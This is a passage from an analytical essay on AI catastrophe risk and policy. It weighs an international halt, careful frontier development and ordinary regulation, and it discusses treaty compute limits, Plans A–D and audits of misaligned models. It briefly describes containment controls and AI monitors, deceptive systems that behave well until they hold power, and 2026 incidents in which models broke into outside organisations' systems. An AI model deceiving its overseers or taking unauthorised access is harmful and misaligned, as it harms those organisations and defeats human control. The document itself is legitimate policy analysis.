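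The book's main answer to that last hope is that people get only one attempt, because a method that works on systems too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first system that can. *More Was Possible*, Collier's review in the magazine Asterisk, argues that this claim depends on a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from below human ability to far above it, and that the book barely defends this assumption. If AI improves more gradually, researchers can learn from each generation and have more than one chance to get it right. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff.

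He is right that even slow progress eventually produces a first system capable of defeating humanity. But slow progress also produces many systems just short of that point, and researchers could learn much more from them than from today's systems. Whether safety research can remove any of the risk therefore depends heavily on whether takeoff is fast.

Even if the book is right about the danger, small improvements still have value, because reducing the risk by one percentage point matters as much when the risk is 99 percent as when it is 5 percent. Better company conduct looks too small to matter only when compared with something that could remove most of the risk, so the argument also depends on a halt having a real chance of working.

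### Whether safety measures could make things worse

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further than Yudkowsky and Soares. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, they argue that safety measures do harm if failure is certain. They imagine a rock climber who is four feet off the ground and asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The onlooker is sure she will fall sooner or later. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but with the chalk she will climb higher and the fall may kill her, so the onlooker should refuse.

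In the AI version, safety measures prevent small failures, so the system grows more powerful before its first serious failure, defined as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people. The argument has four premises. First, a failure will occur. Second, the more powerful people expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse they should expect the world to be. Third, safety measures raise that expected level of power. Fourth, nobody should do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that nobody should adopt safety measures. The argument is offered as a puzzle, and anyone who finds this conclusion repugnant has to decide which premise to reject.

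An optimist can reject the first premise and say that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, such as regulators, programmers and off switches, and that it requires near-perfect precision, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage by acting at random. Even if AI strengthened defence and attack equally, attack would sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happened, the more powerful the system involved would be.

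Another response is to soften the fall by limiting the damage a failing system can do. The paper argues that this faces the same obstacles. It adds that such measures may spread failures out in time, making both very early and very late ones more likely, and that the late ones would do so much damage that the early ones could not compensate. It does allow for exceptions, such as handles fixed to the rock. These would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them on the way down, so they might be a good idea overall.

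The remaining objections are to the focus on the first failure. A worse first failure might teach people more, or the benefits of AI might outweigh even a final disaster. The paper's reply is that its reasoning applies again to every later climb, and that nobody can be confident whether such enormous benefits would outweigh such enormous harms.

They also consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If the police can save only the village, they should obviously do so, even though the first attack to succeed will then be the much bigger one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues respond that AI catastrophe, unlike these attacks, is not certain, and that safety measures could make it happen sooner if AI that seems safe attracts more investment. They concede that the balance is complicated in such cases.

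In the village example, a disaster that kills 10,000 people prevents a larger one only if it makes people stop or slow down. If they carry on, they suffer both, which is a weakness in the argument. The argument also depends on the assumption that failure is certain. If safety measures lower the chance of failure from 95 to 80 percent, they do harm overall only if they make the failure more than about 19 percent worse. If the failure would have meant extinction anyway, it is hard to see how they could make it worse, although the paper suggests that a more powerful AI might enslave and torture people for eternity.

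A halt would stop AI systems from becoming more powerful, and it would not depend on a failure happening first. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from their argument.

### What a halt would contain

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty similar to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its first article, which Barrett and colleagues reproduce, commits each country not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its borders from doing so. Because nobody knows how close superintelligence is, the article also bans activities that "materially advance" toward it. MIRI's technical governance team describes a more detailed version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with the United States and China leading the coalition.

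The draft bans AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover new models trained on that scale. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and move any large group into monitored data centres. The draft sets the limit for unmonitored groups at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The book would allow only eight of the best chips of 2024. According to Collier, mainstream safety organisations think such a policy would be impossible to carry out and would wreck the global economy if anyone managed it.

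Limiting chips is not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the slowest rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in ten years would match one about 59,000 times as large today. At the fastest rate, this would happen in less than three years. Ordinary computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models, and inspectors cannot watch them all. The draft therefore also bans research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines verification.

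A ban on research is harder to police than controls on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of mechanism for checking compliance, but leaves open which research a treaty should restrict. MIRI would rely on intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research, which would make enforcement easier, but not if AI systems could do the research themselves.

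Countries outside the agreement would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition could take stronger measures against a project that continued anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares would support bombing a rogue state's data centres, even if that state threatened nuclear war in return. A halt enforced this way carries its own risk of catastrophe, which counts towards h, the share of risk that remains after a successful halt.

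MIRI expects that the halt may need to last for decades. Researchers would use the time to work on alignment, and governments would prepare for mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. The book also suggests enhancing human intelligence so that more capable people can work on alignment. A shorter pause might be enough if AI could do most of the alignment research, but the draft agreement calls relying on this an irresponsible gamble. AI systems might become too dangerous to trust before they are capable enough to solve the problem.

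### Whether governments would agree

A government that joins a halt has to believe that its rivals are complying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this problem for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's deal between the United States and China, which includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. In the paper's model, the pause lowers risk and development costs for both countries, but each still has an incentive to advance secretly. A country that catches the other in time restarts its own development if recovering its position is worth the extra cost and danger, so discovering cheating could end the pause.

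Leaders are more tempted to cheat on a halt if they think superintelligence is less dangerous. Suppose a secret project either wins its government a large prize or causes a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, cheating is worthwhile when the prize is worth more than a ninth of the harm the catastrophe would do to that government. At 95 percent, the prize would have to be worth more than 19 times that harm. A halt is much easier to sustain if leaders on both sides share the very high estimate. If only the people campaigning for a halt share it, the estimate strengthens their case but doesn't make a halt more likely.

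MIRI wrote in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, but that both would act if their leaders understood the danger. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports developing it and there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

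In September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on superintelligence. This resembles the first stage of MIRI's plan, which starts with confidence-building and transparency and adds restrictions later. But President Donald Trump opposes slowing down. Also in September, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*.

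### A halt that half succeeds

Governments might agree to a halt that covers too few countries. MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Finke puts the gap at about seven months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, MIRI expected the next competitor to catch up in a couple of years. These delays could be useful but are far shorter than the decades that MIRI thinks alignment may need.

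A partial halt could be worse than none. If it applies to the most cautious developers but not the reckless ones, the cautious ones lose their lead and any chance to build defences against dangerous AI first. A halt that restricts training but lets the stock of chips grow could also end in a sudden race. MIRI acknowledges that a country might break out of the agreement it proposes quickly, because the chips would still exist. Destroying them might lengthen the warning of a breakout to a decade or more, but would also shut down the useful AI that already runs on them. MIRI's proposal keeps the chips and relies on inspection.

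The earlier example assumed that a failed push for a halt does no harm. At a baseline risk of 80 percent, the push was better than careful development by only 0.012. Because the push has a 70 percent chance of failing, it loses that advantage if failure raises the risk by more than about 1.7 percentage points.

This objection weakens as the estimated risk approaches certainty, because a failed halt can then raise the risk only slightly. With the same values and a baseline risk of 98 percent, pushing for a halt would still be the better choice even if a failed push made catastrophe certain. Someone who puts the risk at 80 percent has to take the objection much more seriously than someone who puts it at 98 percent, although both estimates fall in the same band.

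### The cost of delay and the risk of a permanent halt

By Bostrom's figure, about 170,000 people die each day. That is roughly 620 million in a decade, or 7.5 percent of the 8.3 billion now alive. This is an upper limit on the lives lost through a ten-year halt, because it assumes superintelligence would have prevented every death. Counting only lives, a ten-year halt would therefore be at most about as bad as a 7.5 percent chance of extinction, and a thirty-year halt at most about as bad as a 22 percent chance. Even the thirty-year halt would be worthwhile for someone who thinks it would lower the risk of extinction from 95 percent to 20.

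The loss would be much greater if the halt never ended. A treaty without an exit clause normally ends only if all its members consent, so a single government could keep the halt going after the danger had passed. MIRI's draft would lift the restrictions once there was a strong record of solving alignment problems, expert agreement that the methods work, and a global project to proceed cautiously. Finke notes that if a particular country had to take part in that project, that country would gain considerable power to prolong the halt. If the treaty also required a period without AI incidents, people who wanted to keep the restrictions might cause incidents on purpose.

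Suppose that a future without superintelligence would lose half its value, and that a halt has a 20 percent chance of becoming permanent. This would add 0.1 to k, the harm from delay, which doubles it in the earlier example. Pushing for a halt would then never be better than careful development that removes a fifth of the risk, however high the risk is. But at a 90 percent risk, pushing for a halt would still be better if careful development removed only 3 percent of that risk, which is closer to what people with very high risk estimates expect.

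History gives more reason to worry about a halt ending too soon. Finke reviews arms control and environmental treaties and finds several withdrawals. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. None of the treaties sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose.

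Finke proposes a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would work out when development can safely resume. If governments then failed to agree on the conditions for resuming, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. They could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. These terms make a permanent halt unlikely and might persuade more governments to join. But they fit poorly with a very high estimate of catastrophic risk, since alignment could easily remain unsolved after seven years, and companies could spend the end of the halt preparing to restart.

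A halt could also leave governments with powers they would be reluctant to give up. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a halt with three other paths: an American national project, continued light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI. They rate a halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium-risk for bad lock-in, such as a lasting global dictatorship. These ratings are their own judgements, and they work for MIRI. According to the draft agreement, the alternative is worse, because without a halt perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence.

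### Whether 10 percent is enough

MIRI's case for a halt does not require governments to share its very high estimate of the risk. Its draft agreement argues that a 10 percent chance of extinction is already unacceptable, and that societies take stringent precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Its main example is nuclear power. Most countries with nuclear power regulate it strictly but still use it, so the comparison supports strong precautions more clearly than a ban. MIRI accepts that bans are usually the wrong way to handle a dangerous technology but argues that superintelligence is an exception.

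In the earlier model, if the baseline risk is 10 percent, a halt that removes four fifths of the risk is worthwhile only if the delay does less harm than an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. At a baseline risk of 25 percent, that limit rises to a 20 percent chance. If we assume the upper limit for lives lost to the delay, a ten-year halt is just worthwhile at 10 percent, but a thirty-year halt does slightly too much harm even at 25 percent. People who also count future generations would accept a much longer halt at either level of risk.

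People who give no estimate of the risk can also support a halt. The 2025 statement calls for scientific agreement and public support, and a person could sign it out of concern about unemployment or the concentration of power. Kraus, who rejects the confidence of Yudkowsky and Soares, still thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. He also thinks less drastic measures could be valuable, especially if alignment turns out to be relatively easy.

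Barnett asks governments only to make sure they could still halt AI later if they chose to. Most of the computing power in AI chips is now in a few large data centres, and very few factories make the best chips, so governments can still track the chips at modest cost. Control becomes far harder once someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, which for Barnett includes one that could do much of the work of building a more dangerous successor. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

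He thinks some obstacles can be reversed, such as the political influence of AI companies or a government's refusal to allow inspections. But he thinks algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model are almost impossible to undo. A government that estimates the risk at 10 percent could therefore start tracking chips now and decide on a halt later, as long as it decided before anyone created such a model.

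## Moderate risk and careful development at the frontier

If the baseline risk of catastrophe is 10 or 40 percent, the world will probably avoid one even without special effort, and better work by developers might prevent many of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Someone who believes this has a reason to help build the most capable systems. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and pledged to give safety more weight than its competitors did, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*.

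In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls this strategy a "middle way". He writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. If one company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, others may compete on safety too, which he calls a "race to the top".

The case for careful development at the frontier has four premises: powerful AI will be built regardless of what careful people do; important safety research needs frontier models; a careful developer can shape industry norms and law; and it matters who builds the first dangerous system. If the first premise is false, the other three matter little, because a careful developer would be creating the danger it hopes to manage.

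### Whether AI is coming regardless

This premise holds only if nobody can stop the other developers and they would probably reach the same point about as soon without the careful one. Amodei defends the first condition in a November 2026 essay quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

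The reaction to his earlier call for a slowdown gives him some support. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump said no and that China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. But the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. If each company keeps going only because it expects the others to, the belief that AI is coming regardless is partly self-fulfilling. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi criticises Amodei for saying flatly that others will go ahead whatever happens, and so ruling out most of what might be done about it.

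The second part has become harder to defend as Anthropic has grown. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It deployed Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. At that point, Anthropic could plausibly say that it was hardly speeding up AI development. By September 2026, Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated progress at the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. If he is right, Anthropic's departure would remove one of the two leaders. AI would probably still come, but it might come later, and the extra time would be valuable if safety research is making progress.

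### What safety researchers need frontier models for

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic gives four reasons why safety research needs large models:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and researchers may be unable to make progress on them without such systems.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Examples are Constitutional AI and debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a judge.
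- Researchers need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow, since their main concern is with future models.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

Events in 2026 support the last reason. Anthropic had mostly pushed for transparency rules because it thought the risks were too unclear for precise regulation. Then its model Claude Mythos Preview disrupted cybersecurity around the world. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei cited that experience in June 2026 as evidence that frontier models pose risks to finance, infrastructure and national security, and he called for mandatory testing. Studying smaller models would probably not have produced the same evidence.

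All four reasons show that researchers need access to frontier models, but not that they must build them. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. If evaluators get full access, they can do some of this research without building models.

But outsiders can't change how a company trains its models, and a procedure described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog depends on being able to do so. Researchers audit a model several times during development, using many methods at once. When they find signs of misalignment, they quickly look for an approximate cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again.

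OpenAI or Google could follow the same procedure. The research premise therefore supports having safety researchers inside frontier companies, but doesn't by itself show that they need a company of their own. Anthropic argues that research isn't enough, because an organisation must also know how to get new safety methods into working systems quickly, and that a developer that cares less about safety may never learn to do this.

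### How a careful developer shapes norms and law

A company can influence an industry only if others copy its practices and those practices are worth copying. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei's account of how the copying happens. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Thezvi likes this but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them.

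OpenAI's promise to accept embedded evaluators is a clearer case, because it came soon after Anthropic's and was about the same measure. It is still only a promise, and its effect on safety depends on what the evaluators can see and what happens when they object.

Anthropic backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's 2026 proposal for federal rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

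A careful developer can also push the law in the wrong direction. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden much state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. The company's influence on law counts in its favour only if its proposals are better than what legislators would otherwise have passed.

It is also unclear how close to the front a company must be to have this influence. Nathan Calvin, who criticised the draft bill, cites a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". But according to thezvi, Amodei admits that a company can lead a race to the top from second place. If so, a careful developer could keep most of its influence while speeding up the race less.

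### Whether it matters who gets there first

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. If developers differ in these respects, the risk depends on which of them builds the first dangerous system.

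Suppose that a rival who built it would have a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful developer would have a 30 percent chance. If only the rival is in the race, the risk is 40 percent. If the careful developer enters and has a 25 percent chance of being first, the risk is

0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 40% = 37.5%

The careful developer lowers the total risk by 2.5 percentage points. But its presence may also speed up the race, leaving less time for safety research and for governments to prepare. If this adds 3 points, the total is 40.5 percent and the careful developer does net harm, even though it is safer than its rival in every respect.

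Even without any acceleration, trying to get there first removes only a sixteenth of the risk, whereas the earlier model assumed that careful development removes a fifth. To remove a fifth, the careful developer would need an 80 percent chance of being first. If its chance stayed at 25 percent, its own risk would have to be 8 percent instead of 30. Few people think any developer is that far ahead of the others on safety.

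Influence on the rival could easily matter more. The rival still gets there first in three cases out of four, so each percentage point off its risk lowers the total by 0.75 points. If the careful developer's example lowered the rival's risk from 40 to 39 percent, the net harm of 0.5 points would become a net benefit of 0.25. If the careful developer instead hired away the rival's most safety-minded staff, and this raised the rival's risk to 41 percent, the net harm would grow to 1.25 points.

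The benefit also depends on whom the careful developer displaces. If the rival's risk is 32 percent, the careful developer lowers the total by only half a point. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years before resigning in September 2026, wrote in his resignation note that neither company was acting responsibly (reproduced in Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). If both companies are similarly reckless, it hardly matters which of them wins. The difference between a careful company and an authoritarian government could be much larger, and the government might also use obedient AI to tighten its control.

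### Racing

The strongest criticism comes from people who once accepted the case for building. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, writes that he joined Anthropic in 2024 because he believed in its mission, and left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with the company in it. He thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by pushing the frontier forward itself, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself, and helping Chinese developers, who can train their models on the outputs of American ones.

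Zarkesh also describes how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually, he says, came to see pushing toward self-improving AI as desirable. At each stage, people who thought Anthropic was more likely than its rivals to do good had an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which they could use to justify compromises on safety. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

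The same belief may have made it harder to judge rivals fairly. If Anthropic's acceleration is justified because nobody else can be trusted, each sign that OpenAI shares its concerns weakens the justification. Zarkesh thinks this gives Anthropic an incentive to stay pessimistic about its competitors. In the example, the careful developer would tend to overestimate the rival's 40 percent and so overestimate how much good it does.

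Defenders of the strategy answer that a race to the top works by example and market pressure, which makes it different from a race to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. thezvi accepts this distinction but says Anthropic is running both races and so encourages others to run both. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff if even the safest company's standards are far too low.

There is also a case for moving fast at first. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* sets out a plan for Magma, an imaginary developer that wants to minimise the chance of catastrophe. Until AI makes AI research more than about three times faster, Magma should scale up its models aggressively. It should devote most of its safety resources to raising awareness of the risks and preparing for extreme security and the use of AI in safety research. Later it might automate its research safely, join a long coordinated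 pause, or deliberately stop being an AI developer.

Magma's early speed could help by giving it a capable model and some influence when the most dangerous period begins. This works only if Magma changes course later. It will still be able to argue for keeping up then, and the argument will sound more urgent because more will be at stake.

### Commercial pressure

Frontier models are expensive, so a careful developer has to attract investors and customers. Their money pays for safety research, but it also gives the company something to lose. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks competition for market share and investors' money is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and he questions whether the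 industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to KTVU. It warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports. Similar pressure existed before the sale. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards until he resigned in February 2026, wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

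Amodei replies with a list of choices that lost Anthropic money or part of its lead, including support for California's SB 53, very strict filters against biological misuse, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the delay of Mythos. thezvi agrees that the losses were substantial, but adds that in several cases other considerations forced the decision, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. Calvin's own list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the end of Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risks are under control.

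Neither list is conclusive, because a company that sacrifices some revenue for safety may still be speeding up the race, and outsiders can rarely tell how large the sacrifice was. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic can judge its decision to postpone training its next model without having seen the original schedule. The blog still believes that the company changed its schedule, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check such claims if companies gave them the plans as well as the models.

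### Legitimacy

If people who believe AI could kill everyone are building it anyway, others may conclude that it can't be so dangerous. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, calls this "tractability washing". In a debate quoted by Albergotti (2025) in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, he accepted that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried, but argued that by building AI they make it acceptable for anyone to build it.

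His opponent, the YouTuber Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem, but he also said that it would be better if nobody were moving toward superintelligence and that Anthropic should approach government differently. The two positions are closer than they look. A careful developer does less to make the race respectable if it publicly asks governments to stop everyone, including itself, than if it presents its own progress as the solution.

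In October 2025, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, made almost the opposite accusation, that Anthropic was spreading fear to obtain regulations that would favour it. Albergotti thinks the company's leaders mean what they say. But suspicion of their motives makes their warnings less useful, and people would more readily believe an organisation that sold no AI.

The careful developers' own models also give reason for doubt. KTVU lists several cases in 2026 in which models from Anthropic and its rivals broke into outside organisations' systems, many of them during tests. A defender can reply that finding and disclosing such failures is part of a careful developer's job, but the 10-point difference in the example depends on the careful developer preventing or containing failures better than its rival.

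### Why the strategy fits moderate risk

thezvi writes that Anthropic is great if the problems are important and difficult but still within reach of the company's methods. This matches the intermediate scenarios in *Core views*. The company's procedure of auditing, rewinding and trying again shows why, if we put some invented numbers on it.

Suppose that each attempt to train a model produces an aligned model, a misaligned model that the audits catch, or a misaligned model that the audits miss. The developer keeps trying until a model passes the audits. The chance that this final model is misaligned is then the share of attempts that produce a misaligned model the audits miss, divided by the share that produce a model that passes.

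| Alignment | Aligned | Misaligned and caught | Misaligned and missed | Risk without audits | Risk after audits and retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Intermediate | 60% | 38% | 2% | 40% | 3% |
| Hard | 1% | 79% | 20% | 99% | 95% |

The audits remove 37 points of risk when alignment is intermediate, but less than 2 when it is easy and about 4 when it is hard. A careful developer with a 25 percent chance of being first, competing with rivals who do no audits, would therefore lower the total risk by about 9 points in the intermediate case, 0.4 in the easy case and 1 in the hard case. If the developer's participation also accelerated AI development enough to add 3 points of risk, it would be harmful overall in the easy and hard cases, but not in the intermediate case.

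The case for careful development is weaker when alignment is easy, because ordinary methods already work for almost everyone. When alignment is hard, hardly any models are aligned, so a model that passes the audits is usually misaligned. More retries don't help, because they only give the developer more chances to find a misaligned model that passes.

The failures would still help show how hard alignment is. When alignment is hard, about four attempts in five fail the audits, compared with fewer than two in five when its difficulty is intermediate. Anthropic says that a developer that keeps failing in the same way should change its plans and try to explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable. But a company that needs a new product may be tempted to keep trying until an attempt passes.

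Careful developers' plans also contain many steps. *We need breadth first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists eight conditions behind Google's April 2025 safety plan and argues that the plan fails if any one is false. If each condition independently has a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is only 43 percent. At 95 percent each, it is 66 percent.

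The argument for very high risk has the same weakness. But a failed plan doesn't have to end in catastrophe, and some of Google's conditions have backups. For example, the AI that helps align its successors could itself be aligned, or its misalignment could be easy to spot. The post recommends adding more such alternatives. They are most useful at moderate risk, when each has a fair chance of working but none is reliable. If alignment is extremely hard, the backups will probably fail together.

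### What careful work can achieve with more or less political will

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, sorted strategies by the political will behind them in a 2025 post, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. The same letters appear in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which names him as one of its six authors, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, summarises its options:

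- Plan S: shut down AI development.
- Plan A: the United States and China agree to slow down together.
- Plan B: the United States sabotages other countries' projects to gain time.
- Plan C: the leader "burns the lead", using its head start to be more careful.
- Plan D: everyone races to superintelligence.

Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, Anthropic, OpenAI and their Chinese counterparts would keep training models, but in data centres that the US and Chinese governments could inspect. The governments would set a limit on capability and raise it at the same rate for both countries. In the mid-2030s, they would pause development once AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts, and use large numbers of these systems to work on alignment.

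Nobody would have to trust these systems fully. Guards would search people leaving the data centres, slow network connections would make it impractical to copy a model out, and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Alexander thinks such controls could contain systems at this level but not a superintelligence. Since every company would face the same limits, a company would no longer fall behind by being careful.

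Under Plan C, the leader has only as much time as its head start allows. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei has said Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June 2026. Plan A, by contrast, is meant to gain ten years. Under Plan D, a careful developer can take only the safety measures that let it keep its place, apart from any it can persuade others to adopt. Thezvi thinks the world is still mostly on this path.

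Kokotajlo puts the risk about 55 percentage points lower under something like Plan A than on the current path, which suggests how much political will could matter. On these estimates, raising the probability of such a deal by 5 percentage points would lower the total risk by about 2.75 points, slightly more than the careful developer in the earlier example achieved by sometimes getting there first. Lowering the probability of a deal by 5 points would raise the risk by the same amount.

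Greenblatt says that Plan A is unlikely but worth pushing for, because even a partial or poorly executed version could help. He thinks verification and very strong transparency would achieve a good deal by themselves. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that the plan would work as written. He expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers, but thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

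A careful developer could help bring about such a deal, since governments and rivals may listen to a company with something to lose. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with raising awareness of the risks and working with politicians on regulation, but thinks its hostile view of its competitors and China has held back cooperation. He thinks OpenAI made a significant gesture by publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which companies normally guard closely. Companies could use such figures to agree on a pace of development.

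Any measure would favour some companies over others, and Zarkesh notes that OpenAI may have picked one that suits it. Loss figures are also only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. Anthropic could therefore reasonably object to almost any proposal, and Zarkesh worries that even the company would struggle to tell those objections apart from its interest in staying ahead.

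## Low risk and ordinary regulation

If the baseline risk is 1 percent, removing all of it would lower the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. A badly run halt, or one more competitor in the race, could easily add that much risk. In the earlier example, careful development was better than ordinary regulation only when the baseline risk was above 5 percent. People who think catastrophe is unlikely therefore tend to want governments to regulate AI much as they regulate medicines, aircraft and banks.

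### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who decline to put a probability on catastrophe, make the best-developed case for ordinary regulation in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" for technologies as major as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

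They get this timescale by treating the invention of AI methods, the development of products and their adoption as separate processes, each with its own speed limits. Electricity did little to raise factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and working practices around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

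Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In practice it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this, and the rules that follow them, to keep AI out of important decisions until it has done well in less important ones.

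AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the medical example. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision, so this use falls short of automating medicine. But the finding weakens the claim that institutions control when AI enters dangerous work.

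Narayanan and Kapoor's view of catastrophe depends on that claim. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their thesis that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so society has many chances to intervene between a new capability and its effects. If a robot broke traffic laws or stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run something important. A deceptive system might behave well until it had power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can look for signs of deception by examining a system's internals and using other AI systems.

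However, a system that breaks into computers doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it. In several of the 2026 incidents, models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. These incidents were far from a takeover, but slow adoption did nothing to prevent them.

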